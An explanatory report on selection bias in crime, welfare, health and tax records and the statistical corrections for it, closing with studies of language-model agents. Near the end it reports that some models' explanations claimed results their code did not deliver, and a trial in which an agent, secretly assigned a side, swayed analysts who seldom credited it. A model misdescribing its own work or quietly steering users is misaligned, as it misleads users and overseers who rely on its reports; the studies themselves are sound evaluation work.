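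De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the officials' agreement as evidence. They first train a model to predict the officials' decisions, which are all on file. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that a case will be investigated, they treat the officials' judgement as the true outcome and add the case to the training data. They can then apply inverse-probability weights to the remaining cases.

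They tested this on calls to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, the Pittsburgh area whose screening tool Eubanks criticised. The model predicted whether officials would remove a child from home within two years. Adding the officials' judgements didn't change its overall accuracy, probably because there were few calls that caseworkers were almost certain to screen out. The researchers then altered the data so that caseworkers investigated only the most suspicious calls and were always right to screen out the rest. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the calls caseworkers had screened out, and testing it only on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem.

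The data were altered on the assumption that officials are right when they agree, so this experiment can't show how often they are. That assumption may be reasonable when doctors agree that a patient doesn't need a scan, but it would be a poor one when police all avoid patrolling the same district, because the method would then label the district as free of crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that officials may agree because they share a misconception, and left that case for later work.

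### Modelling violations and detection together

Inspectors can look at a building and still miss a defect. The economist Jonathan Feinstein proposed a method for this problem in 1990, called detection-controlled estimation. It models the file as the product of two probabilities:

P(violation on file) = P(violation) × P(detection, if there is a violation)

Crime files are ambiguous because they reflect the same product of event rate and recording probability. Feinstein's method also uses information about who carried out each inspection, and assumes that an inspector's thoroughness affects whether a violation is detected but not whether the building had one.

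Suppose three inspectors visit similar buildings and report violations in 12%, 9% and 6% of them. Since the buildings are alike, the second inspector must detect three quarters as many violations as the first, and the third half as many. The true rate is still unknown, because it could be 12% if the first inspector detects every violation, or 20% if that inspector detects only 60% of them.

To estimate the total number of violations, a researcher has to assume that the best inspector finds everything or choose a mathematical form for each probability, much as Heckman's correction relies on the normal curve. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing inspectors than for counting violations. Even the comparison fails if the department sends its toughest inspectors to the worst buildings. An inspector who reports violations that don't exist will also look like the most thorough one,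 unless the model allows for false findings.

### Lenient judges

The level is easier to determine for bail, because a judge who released everyone would reveal every outcome. Contraction, the test in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses the most lenient judge's cases to compare a model with a stricter judge. It works even if judges act on facts that aren't in the files. But it can only test a model at release rates up to the lenient judge's. If that judge releases 90% of defendants, contraction can show how the model would do if it released 70%, but not 95%. A developer also can't use it to fill in the missing training data.

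Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, go further by extrapolating from lenient judges to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. They used a similar method in 2022 to measure racial discrimination in bail decisions. This approach requires courts to assign cases roughly at random, so that every judge sees the same mix of defendants.

In an invented example, three judges release 60%, 70% and 80% of defendants, and 24%, 27% and 30% of those they release fail to return. The failure rate rises by three points for every ten-point rise in the release rate, so a straight line through the data predicts a 36% failure rate if everyone were released. The most lenient judge's cases alone give worst-case bounds of 24% to 44%. The extrapolation gives a single figure within that range by assuming that the trend continues among the 20% of defendants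 whom that judge detained. If all of them would have failed to return, the true rate would be 44%, and the judges' records would be the same.

Arnold and colleagues studied a similar gap left by real judges at New York City arraignments from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants overall, and some released 85% or more. The researchers extrapolated the average rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and how misconduct varied with race and with each fact in the defendant's file. These figures are enough to fit a linear risk model for all defendants, including those the judges detained.

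The corrected model's mean squared error was about 12.5% lower than that of a conventional model trained on released defendants. But the correction barely changed the racial gap in scores. The conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than White defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. This gap came mainly from the model's inputs. For example, among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction, which raised their scores.

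Arnold and colleagues removed the gap by subtracting from each input the average difference between Black and White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted model's error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. The adjustment uses race explicitly, and the researchers say its legal standing in the United States is unclear.

The improvement in accuracy calls for some caution, because the researchers calculated the errors for all defendants from the same extrapolation that they used to build the model. The method also assumes that judges influence misconduct only by deciding whom to release. That assumption would be false if, for example, a judge frightened defendants into turning up for court.

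The method corrects for judges' decisions about release, but new arrests are recorded by police. If police watch some released defendants more closely than others, the corrected risk still reflects that difference. Arnold and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which courts record, so the main findings don't depend on arrests.

### The most active officers

Arrest files are harder to correct because nobody has a list of the people police could have arrested but didn't. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) estimate the racial make-up of that group from differences between officers. They linked 134,361 arrests in Chicago and Seattle to about 2.2 million shifts worked by nearly 5,000 officers. They then calculated how many arrests each officer made per shift, adjusting for where and when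 the officer worked.

The method assumes that officers with the same assignment come across the same people, and that the most active officers arrest everyone whom any colleague would arrest. If both assumptions hold, the most active officers' arrests show who was at risk of arrest.

Suppose 100 people, 50 of them Black, do something that could lead to an arrest. The most active officer arrests all 100, so 50% of that officer's arrests are of Black people. A colleague who encounters the same people arrests 12 of the Black people and 8 of the others, so 60% of the colleague's arrests are of Black people. The difference between 60% and 50% comes from the colleague's choices about whom to arrest.

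Black civilians made up 56% of the people arrested in the two cities. The share fell steadily with officer activity, to about 49% among the most active 1% of officers. If the assumptions hold, police arrested about 9.6% of the non-Black people at risk, and the rate for Black people at risk was three percentage points higher.

This changes the estimate of racial disparity in the use of force. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 points higher, or about 2.85%. The corrected gap is

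Black force rate − k × non-Black force rate

where *k* is the non-Black arrest rate divided by the Black arrest rate. The racial shares give *k* = (0.494 ÷ 0.506) ÷ (0.562 ÷ 0.438) = 0.76, so the gap is 2.85 − 0.76 × 2.3, or 1.1 points, twice the uncorrected figure. The formula has the same form as the one Knox and colleagues used for police stops, with 1 − ρ in place of *k*. Knox and colleagues had to take ρ from other studies, whereas Goncalves and colleagues estimate *k* from differences between officers in the same files.

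The size of the correction depends on how the researchers define the most active officers and allow for error in measuring their activity. Alternative choices put the Black share of people at risk between 41% and 54%, and the corrected gap in force between about 0.8 and 1.6 points, compared with 0.55 uncorrected. About 70% of the main estimate remains after accounting for sex, age and type of offence, which the researchers see as a sign that discrimination by officers plays an important role.

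The data passed a statistical test of the two assumptions, but the test is strict only for officers who make nearly as many arrests as the most active ones. To pass, an officer who makes 99% as many must arrest almost the same racial mix of people, while one who makes a tenth as many could arrest any mix. On average, officers make about 11% as many arrests as the most active ones.

The estimate of 49% describes people whom at least one officer would have arrested, a different group from people who committed offences. If every officer overlooked offences in some district, the people who committed them would be missing from the estimate too. If every officer arrested Black people on weaker evidence, the estimate would include those arrests. Goncalves and colleagues consider this unlikely to be a large problem because Black and non-Black people at risk of arrest were much more alike in age,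 sex and offence than those who were arrested. They also calculate that if a tenth of the people in the estimate should not have been included, the Black share of the rest would be between 44% and 55%, still below the 56% in the files.

The researchers applied their correction to Fryer's results on police shootings in Houston, where Black people in the files were less likely than others to be shot. The correction moved all six estimates towards or past zero, but only one became positive, and only slightly. Applying it to Houston assumes that selection there was proportionally the same as in Chicago and Seattle.

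An agent could use differences between officials in this way only if its files identified who handled each case, which the yearly totals for districts A and B don't. The table lists each method with its main assumptions and most likely failure.

| Method | Main assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heckman's correction | Normally distributed errors, a list of unrecorded cases, and a variable that affects recording but not the outcome | No convincing variable exists, and the answer changes with the researcher's choices |
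| Inverse-probability weighting | Every case has some chance of being on record, and the files contain all the facts that affect both recording and outcome | Officials act on unwritten facts or never record some kinds of case |
| Officials' judgements as outcomes | Officials who consistently agree are right | A shared mistake enters the training data |
| Detection-controlled estimation | Inspectors visit similar buildings, and the model has the right form for detection | The estimated number of violations is too high or too low |
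| Contraction | Judges receive similar cases | Even the most lenient judge detains many people |
| Extrapolation from lenient judges | Judges receive similar cases and affect outcomes only through release, and the trend continues | Defendants whom every judge detains don't follow the trend |
| Comparison with the most active officers | Officers meet the same people, and the most active arrest anyone a colleague would | Biases and blind spots that all officers share remain |

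## Using surveys, inspections and random checks to recover true rates

Corrections that use only an institution's files depend on assumptions about how its staff chose which cases to record. Researchers can rely less on these assumptions if they collect data that the staff's choices didn't affect, such as a survey of randomly chosen residents or a random sample of tax audits. These data give an estimate of the true event rate, and dividing the recorded rate by that estimate gives the probability that an event is recorded.

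### A survey of the two districts

Police files for district A list 40 victims among 1,000 residents. Suppose a researcher interviews 500 residents chosen at random, and 50 of them (10%) say they were victims. District A therefore had about 100 victims, and the police recorded about 40% of them.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is

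p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* at 0.1 and *n* at 500, the interval runs from 7.4% to 12.6%, or 74 to 126 offences. The recording probability is then between 0.32 (40 ÷ 126) and 0.54 (40 ÷ 74). The formula assumes the sample is a small part of the population. This sample covers half the district, so the correct interval is narrower, at about 81 to 119 offences.

If a survey of 500 people in district B also finds 50 victims, the same formula gives a recording probability there between 0.16 and 0.27, clearly lower than in A. With 1,000 interviews across the two districts, the interval for the ratio of A's crime to B's is about 0.7 to 1.45. This rules out the two-to-one ratio in the police files, which the files alone couldn't do even if they covered a century.

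Surveys are much less precise for rare events and small areas. If five in every 1,000 residents suffered a robbery, a survey of 500 residents would include about two or three victims. Police files contain many more cases, with dates and addresses, so researchers often use a survey to estimate how likely crimes are to be recorded, then apply those probabilities to the files.

### People who don't answer

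Surveys have their own selection process. Suppose the 500 people in A's sample include 50 victims, and half of them answer, compared with 70% of the others. The researcher receives 340 replies, 25 of them from victims, and estimates that 7.4% of residents were victims. The police then appear to record 54% of offences when they record 40%.

Survey organisations usually weight the replies by age, sex and other known characteristics, but this doesn't remove the error if victims within each group are less likely to answer than non-victims. Some victims also answer but don't mention the crime.

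Manski's worst-case bounds apply here too. If none of the 160 people who didn't answer were victims, the share of victims in the sample is 5%, and if all of them were, it is 37%. That range is wide, but narrower than the 4% to 100% consistent with the police files alone.

### Arrests as a share of all violent crime

*Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) combined police files with the National Crime Victimization Survey to estimate how often a violent crime leads to an arrest. The main analysis used about 3.3 million police records from 16 states for 2006 to 2015, and 11,145 incidents from survey interviews between 2003 and 2020. Each incident had one victim and one offender.

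The researchers couldn't match individual survey answers to police records, so they used the survey to model the chance that the police learn of a crime, based on details such as the type of crime, injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender. They then weighted each police record by one divided by that chance. Suppose the files contain 60 assaults of a kind the police learn about 60% of the time and 40 of a kind they learn about 40% of the time. After weighting, the files represent 100 assaults of each kind, or 200 in total. If the police made 30 arrests, the arrest rate is 30% of recorded assaults but 15% of all assaults.

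An older method divided the number of recorded crimes by an average reporting rate for each type of crime and race of offender. This can mislead because the survey and the police files contain different mixtures of cases. In the survey, the victim knew the offender in about 60% of the aggravated assaults that the police learned of, compared with 85% of the aggravated assaults in the police files.

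Fogliato and colleagues estimated that the police files contained 44% of violent offences by white offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Arrests followed 49% of recorded offences by white offenders and 37% of those by Black offenders. When unrecorded offences were included, the arrest rates were 21% and 17%. After adjustment for the details of the crime, white offenders were still more likely to be arrested for robbery, but arrest rates differed little for assaults and sex offences.

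Correcting for unreported crimes also removed a misleading association between guns and arrests. In the police files alone, arrests seemed much less likely when the offender had a gun. To see how uneven reporting can create this pattern, suppose there are 100 crimes with a gun and 100 without, and each group leads to 24 arrests. If the police learn of 80 of the gun crimes but only 40 of the others, the arrest rate in the files is 30% for gun crimes and 60% for the others, even though guns made no difference.

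The estimates assume that people in those 16 states report crimes as often as survey respondents with similar cases do. They also assume that the police record every crime they learn of. The police don't, so the researchers describe the arrest rates as upper limits. The figures for sex offences are especially uncertain, because a more flexible model gave substantially higher reporting rates.

### Scheduled inspections and complaints

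Cities can check some problems directly. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints from 2021 to 2023 with about 1.04 million inspection ratings. The ratings covered only five of the 139 kinds of problem in the complaints, including street damage and rats.

An inspection that follows a complaint shares the complaint's selection effects, so the researchers tried to exclude such inspections. Because city data don't give the reason for each rat inspection, they kept only inspections where the city had checked many other buildings in the same small area that week, as it does when it inspects a neighbourhood block by block.

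Their model predicts the condition of each neighbourhood, using information from adjacent ones, and separately predicts

chance of a complaint = σ(α × rating + θ × demographics)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Places with both ratings and complaints show how residents respond to a given condition, which determines α and θ. The model can then interpret complaints from places that nobody has inspected.

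On later data, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true ratings across the five kinds of problem with ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model trained only on complaints. The complaints-only model was better at predicting complaints, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24. A city that judged the two models by how well they forecast its complaint log would therefore have chosen the one that was much worse at predicting the condition of its streets.

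Much of the improvement came from the inspections themselves. Complaints helped most when ratings were scarce and complaints predicted them reasonably well, as with rats. The model assumes that people report the 134 kinds of problem without ratings much as they report the other five on average. The researchers could test this assumption only with artificial ratings, which they had generated so that reporting was similar across problems.

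Systems that learn to act on complaints don't necessarily correct for differences in reporting. Aldridge and colleagues designed agents that sort New York building complaints and receive a reward for treating neighbourhoods equally. The reward measures fairness relative to the number of complaints, so it inherits these differences. The researchers list correcting for this as a priority for later work.

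### Floods next door

Without inspections, researchers can sometimes use what they know about how a problem spreads. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, studied street flooding in New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021. If residents report floods all around an area but not in it, the area probably flooded too. In their model, the chance that an area flooded, given its neighbours, is

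1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

where *S* is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones. θ₀ sets how common floods are and θ₁ how strongly neighbours resemble each other.

The researchers estimated θ₁ at 0.15. If we set θ₀ to zero for illustration, an area with five flooded neighbours has an 82% chance of flooding, and one with five dry neighbours has an 18% chance. If residents report half of all floods, and no report comes from either area, the chances fall to 69% and 10%. In practice, it is also uncertain which neighbours flooded, so the model estimates all the areas together.

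Agostini and colleagues trained the model on reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm and used it to predict which areas would report floods later. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.65 for a simple method based on the share of neighbouring areas with reports. A version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere also scored 0.68, but the two versions recommended different places for inspection, and the uniform-rate version gave less help to non-white residents. Testing against later reports therefore couldn't show which version was right about the floods.

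In simulations, where the researchers knew which areas had flooded, the full model identified unreported floods with an AUC of only 0.64. It would also perform poorly if a whole group of adjoining areas rarely reported anything, because a lack of reports across the group would look the same as a lack of flooding. The researchers suggest adding data from flood sensors.

### Diseases with a known total

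Health researchers often know roughly how common a disease is, even if they don't know which untested people have it. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) used this knowledge to predict breast cancer among 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank. About 51% of them had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of the women tested. Breast cancer statistics suggested that about 2% of the whole group would develop it.

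In this group, 51% of the women were tested and 3% of those had cancer, so tested women with cancer make up about 1.5% of the whole group. If 2% of the whole group has cancer, the other 0.5% must be among the untested 49%, whose average risk is therefore about 1%. Without that known total, the share of the whole group with cancer could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%.

The total doesn't show which untested women are at risk. To estimate that, the researchers modelled both cancer and testing, and allowed for facts that doctors knew but the files lacked. They also assumed that some characteristics, such as height, affect testing only through a woman's risk of cancer. They didn't assume this for race, deprivation, age or genetic risk, which could affect testing in other ways.

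Without the known total, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts medical evidence. Few women under 50 have routine screening in Britain, so the younger women who had a mammogram were at unusually high risk. With the total included, the estimate rose with age.

Some untested women returned for a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the risk ranking. Of those in the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1% had cancer in the later period, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. This suggests that the ranking is useful, although women who return may differ from those who don't. The 2% total comes from cancer statistics, which leave out undiagnosed cases. For a disease that doctors often miss, such a total would make untested people look healthier than they are.

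### Assault reports on campuses

Estimates of true rates can depend heavily on the outside information used. American colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults that students report to them. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) uses these counts from 1,973 institutions for 2014 to 2019 to estimate how many assaults actually happened.

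From the counts alone, the researchers could estimate only the assault rate multiplied by the reporting probability. To separate the two, they used the national victim survey to set priors, probability distributions expressing what they believed before seeing the counts. The priors centred on 4.1 assaults per 1,000 students a year and a reporting probability of 22%.

Reported assaults rose by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018. Bradshaw and Blei's model estimated that the share of assaults reported rose from 17.3% to 24.2%, while the assault rate stayed between about 2.6 and 2.8 per 1,000. They conclude that more reporting is a more likely explanation for the rise than more assaults.

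That conclusion depends partly on their priors. At a college where students report 20% of assaults, the priors make a change to 29% in one year about as likely as a 10% change in the assault rate, so the model tends to attribute a sudden increase to reporting. The survey's yearly figures for people aged 18 to 20 instead suggest that sexual assaults became more common, rising from 1.2 per 1,000 in 2014 to 10.1 in 2018, though the 2014 figure is unreliable.

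The researchers acknowledge that some victims may not tell an interviewer about an assault. More years of college data wouldn't correct the resulting error. The redesigned national survey found 62% more rapes and sexual assaults than the old version in the same year. If the true number on campuses were 62% higher than the model estimated, the estimated share reported in 2018 would fall from 24% to about 15%, and the published counts would be just as likely under those figures. The researchers' estimates of how colleges differ were more stable than their estimates of the overall level.

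### What random tax audits showed

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits by looking for likely underpayment, but it also audits a random sample of taxpayers to learn how much tax goes unpaid. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly 72,000 random audits to examine the targeted ones.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated lower and upper bounds on the disparity, which showed that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

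Black claimants might simply have underpaid more. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because they reveal underpayment only among people the IRS chose to audit. For people of a given race who underpaid by a given amount, Bayes' rule gives

audit rate = share of audited people who underpaid that amount × overall audit rate ÷ share of all people who underpaid that amount

with every term calculated within that race. Random audits supply the last term. Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, half of those audited underpaid by over $5,000, and random audits show that 20% of the whole group did. The IRS then audits 5% of the people in the group who underpaid that much (0.5 × 0.02 ÷ 0.2).

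Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants tended to underpay more than other claimants, but that the IRS audited them at a higher rate at every level of underpayment.

The random audits also let the researchers test other ways of choosing whom to audit, since they knew the outcome for everyone in the sample. Choosing claimants to recover the most unpaid tax would have meant auditing Black claimants at a lower rate than others. Much of the actual gap in audit rates came from a policy of looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Looking for all unpaid tax would find more of it, but each audit would cost more because checking business income takes more work.

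Even in random audits, auditors miss some hidden income, especially among the very rich, though this matters less for people who claim a low-income credit.

### Collecting tax and measuring it

An agency can combine targeted and random checks. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested ways to do this using data from the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated the audited returns as the whole population, let each method choose 600 returns a year, and measured how much unpaid tax it found and how well it estimated the average underpayment.

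Adaptive bin sampling groups tax returns by predicted underpayment and selects more for audit from the groups with high predictions. Every return keeps a known chance of selection, so inverse-probability weights can correct the estimate of average underpayment. The agency sets these probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to infer them from officials' past choices.

The table compares four methods. Bias is how far a method's estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is the standard deviation of its estimates between runs.

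| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Auditing a few tax returns at random, in addition to those with the highest predictions, cut the bias in the estimates by more than half and reduced the tax found by only about 5%. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bin sampling because the IRS wants estimates that are right on average. The researchers call biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses.

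However, a single estimate from adaptive bin sampling was typically much further from the truth, with an error of about 31% when bias and spread are combined, compared with 10% for the highest predictions plus random audits. The case for adaptive bin sampling, which is unbiased, is stronger when an agency has a larger budget or averages over many years, because the spread then shrinks. A bias may not shrink, and nobody could measure it without random audits.

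### Why an agent should check some low-scored cases

A learning agent that examines only cases with high scores may never discover its mistakes about the rest. Suppose a city's agent inspects a type of building only if it expects at least 20% of those buildings to have defects. The true figure for one type is 30%, but the agent's first ten inspections find defects in only one building. It estimates 10% and stops inspecting, so the estimate never changes. The chance of finding defects in at most one of the ten buildings is about 15%. If the agent had overestimated the risk instead, it would have kept inspecting and corrected its estimate.

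Now suppose the city has 400 of these buildings and the agent inspects 5% of them at random despite their low score. Those 20 inspections will find about six defects. The first ten inspections found one, so the total is now about seven defects in 30 inspections, or 23%. The agent then starts inspecting these buildings regularly.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) argues that, under selective labels, improving a predictive model isn't enough to produce good decisions, and that a system should learn the decision rule directly. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that research on fairness mostly uses fixed rules, which always treat identical cases the same way. Learning often requires some randomness, so that every kind of case has a chance of being examined.

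### The burden of random checks

Random checks fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In the IRS experiment, 53% of random audits found less than $200, compared with 36.5% when the agency followed the highest predictions. If 1% of cars carried illegal weapons, police would need to search about 1,500 cars to estimate that share within half a percentage point, and about 1,485 of those drivers would be innocent.

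Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a check if a computer makes the choice and an officer can't override it. But a check can still burden some people more than others. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes a taxpayer's refund during an audit, which hurts people with little money most. In the IRS experiment, methods that found more tax also tended to choose people with higher incomes, so more randomness would have meant more audits of people on lower incomes.

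The potential harm from random checks also differs between institutions. Inspecting an extra elevator takes an inspector's time, while investigating a randomly chosen family for child abuse could harm the family. An agency can limit random selection to cases that officials might reasonably decide either way, but it will then learn little about cases with very low scores.

Surveys are usually less intrusive than searches. Researchers can ask people about burglaries or assaults they suffered, or about their own drug use, as in the health survey used in the Oakland study.

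## How language-model agents handle selected records today

Surveys, random checks and statistical corrections help only when the analyst realises they are needed. That analyst may now be a language model, which can write the code for a risk model from a short description of the data. Researchers have tested whether language models detect that an institution's decisions shaped its records, and what they write about crime and safety when given no records.

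### Code for a risk model

Zhang and Coston published the most direct test in November 2026. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic requests like those an analyst at a public agency might make. Each request described a setting, listed the columns in the data, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code to predict an outcome for each person. In all three settings, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes, so the code had to account for decision dependency.

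| | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to investigate a call to a hotline | Whether to enrol a patient in a care programme | Whether to enrol a jobseeker in training |
| Outcome on file | New report within six months | Later cost of care | Later earnings |
| What the code should predict | Risk of a new report if nobody investigates | Cost without the programme | Earnings without the training |
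| Data | Artificial records modelled on Allegheny County's | Artificial records based on the hospital patients in the 2019 study of racial bias | LaLonde's training programme and a survey comparison group |

The researchers accepted three solutions. The code could train only on people who had not received the help. It could train on everyone, with the help as an input, and set that input to "no help" when predicting. Or it could weight the people who had not received the help by the inverse of their probability of not receiving it. All three give the right answer only if the files contain the facts that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

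Zhang and Coston used seven versions of the request, ranging from no hint to a full statement of the target, the assumption and the method. They sent each version to each model 30 times per dataset and collected 9,240 responses. In August they tested six older models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. In September they added Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. The table shows how often the code dealt with decision dependency.

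| Request | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of the setting | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

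The newer models differed a lot. Without a hint, Opus 5.5 wrote suitable child-welfare code in 24 of 30 responses, Fable 5.1 in seven of 30, and the other three models in three of 90 combined.

The models may have scored high on employment partly because the data were familiar. Zhang and Coston suspect that the training data included research on LaLonde's data, much of which deals with this sort of problem. They renamed columns and slightly altered the numbers to disguise the published datasets, but some responses still named a source. An agency's own files would be less familiar, so the child-welfare figure is probably a better guide to how a model would handle them.

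The health-care score is the lowest, but the mistake matters less there on average because only about 0.9% of the patients were in the programme. If the programme cut each participant's costs by $5,000, a model trained on everyone would predict costs about $45 too low on average. The error would be larger among very ill patients, averaging $1,000 if a fifth of them were in the programme. The code that passed the test still used cost as a stand-in for medical need, and Zhang and Coston point out that correcting for decision dependency doesn't solve that problem.

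### Mentioning the problem without fixing it

Many responses described the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code. Without a hint, the newer models did this in 57% of their child-welfare responses, 40% of their health-care responses and 14% of their employment responses. In child welfare, 120 of 150 explanations mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but only 34 of those 120 came with code that dealt with this effect. In employment, roughly 120 explanations mentioned it, and about 100 of those came with code that dealt with it.

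The models therefore had the relevant knowledge more often than they used it. One possible reason is that they took the request literally. The request without a hint asked for a prediction of new reports and did not say that staff wanted the risk without an investigation. Code that predicts new reports under the county's past practice does what the user asked, and a note that this differs from the risk without an investigation is useful. Of the 86 child-welfare responses that mentioned the problem but didn't fix it, 63 warned that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention, so a careful reader of those responses would have known to ask for something else. In health care, only 25 of 60 such responses included the warning.

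The results with the plain description support this reading. That description covered how the help affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, but did not specify the target. The newer models still wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, so they could infer the target and choose a method once they had those facts.

However, the plain description already contained much of the diagnosis. An analyst who writes that services reduce a family's later risk has noticed the main difficulty. An analyst who hasn't thought about it will probably omit that sentence and get the results in the table's "no hint" rows.

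Older models' responses also sometimes described results that their code didn't deliver. In one response, the code trained a model on both investigated and uninvestigated calls, but the response described the model as ranking cases by their risk if not investigated. Misleading claims of this kind appeared in 8.1% of the older models' responses to three plain-language descriptions, but in only two of the newer models' 1,350 responses.

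Training only on people who received no help assumes that caseworkers acted only on facts in the files. If they used other facts, even suitable code can give wrong predictions, so users need to know about this assumption. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to use this method, only 21% of the responses named any assumption behind it. In child welfare, 54 responses named one, and 29 of those came from Opus 5.5.

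The measurements seem sound. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses, and in a sample of 105 from the newer models, its verdict on the code matched a researcher's in 104. However, nobody ran the code, and the models could not explore the full data or ask the user a question. An agent that could do both might find the problem more often.

Decision dependency is also one of the easier selection effects to spot, because the file has a column showing who received help, whereas a police file has none for unreported burglaries. Zhang and Coston chose decision dependency partly because it has a concrete fix, and they leave other problems, such as poor stand-ins for the real outcome, to later work. A model that passes their test could still treat a police file as a complete record of crime.

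### Analysts who follow their agents

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that gives some reason to doubt that a skilled analyst would catch a poor choice of target before anyone uses the model. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, analysed data for an invented farming cooperative to recommend whether it should expand or end an advice service for farms. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

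The analysis involved four choices, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each had two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly for that option, and the participants didn't know that the agent had been assigned a side.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent argued against them than if it agreed. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

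The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's preference for expanding or ending the service, which was assigned by coin flip, moved recommendations by 17 points, not quite a statistically significant effect (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The choice of method may therefore have influenced the recommendation through the estimate it produced. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This doesn't matter much for the 86% result, which is far from 50%, but it is a reason to be more careful with the weaker results.

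According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes instead of 90. An agency that bans agents to protect its analysts' independence could easily end up with worse analyses.

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. It is harder to defend predicting recorded outcomes when the decision depends on the risk people would face without help, and specialists in causal inference are unusually likely to notice that problem. Many analysts at police forces and welfare agencies presumably have less training in causal inference. The trial therefore doesn't show how often people would accept a poor target, and Zhang and Coston didn't test analysts. But together the two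 studies suggest that human reviewers may often keep a model's default choice. If many agencies use the same model, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

### Drones that came back

An agent that runs its own experiments can gather data that the original files lack. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in July, tests whether agents do this well. The agent designs a drone by dividing protection among seven parts, including the engine, wings and antenna. It learns how many drones survive each flight but can inspect damage only on those that return.

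In one family of scenarios, bad weather can break a drone's antenna. A working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to return. Suppose 100 drones fly and the weather breaks half the antennas. If 80% of the drones with broken antennas survive and 50% of the others do, 40 drones return with a broken antenna and 25 with a working one. An agent that sees so many broken antennas may decide to strengthen them. If every antenna then survives the weather, only 50 of 100 drones will return instead of 65.

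Chen and colleagues ran 30 models on 14 scenarios, some of which involved measurement errors or hidden causes rather than selection alone. Each agent had 200 drones for up to ten test flights before it submitted a design for a final fleet of 1,000. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%. The best possible designs would have achieved 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Some simple programs without a language model did as well as the weaker agents.

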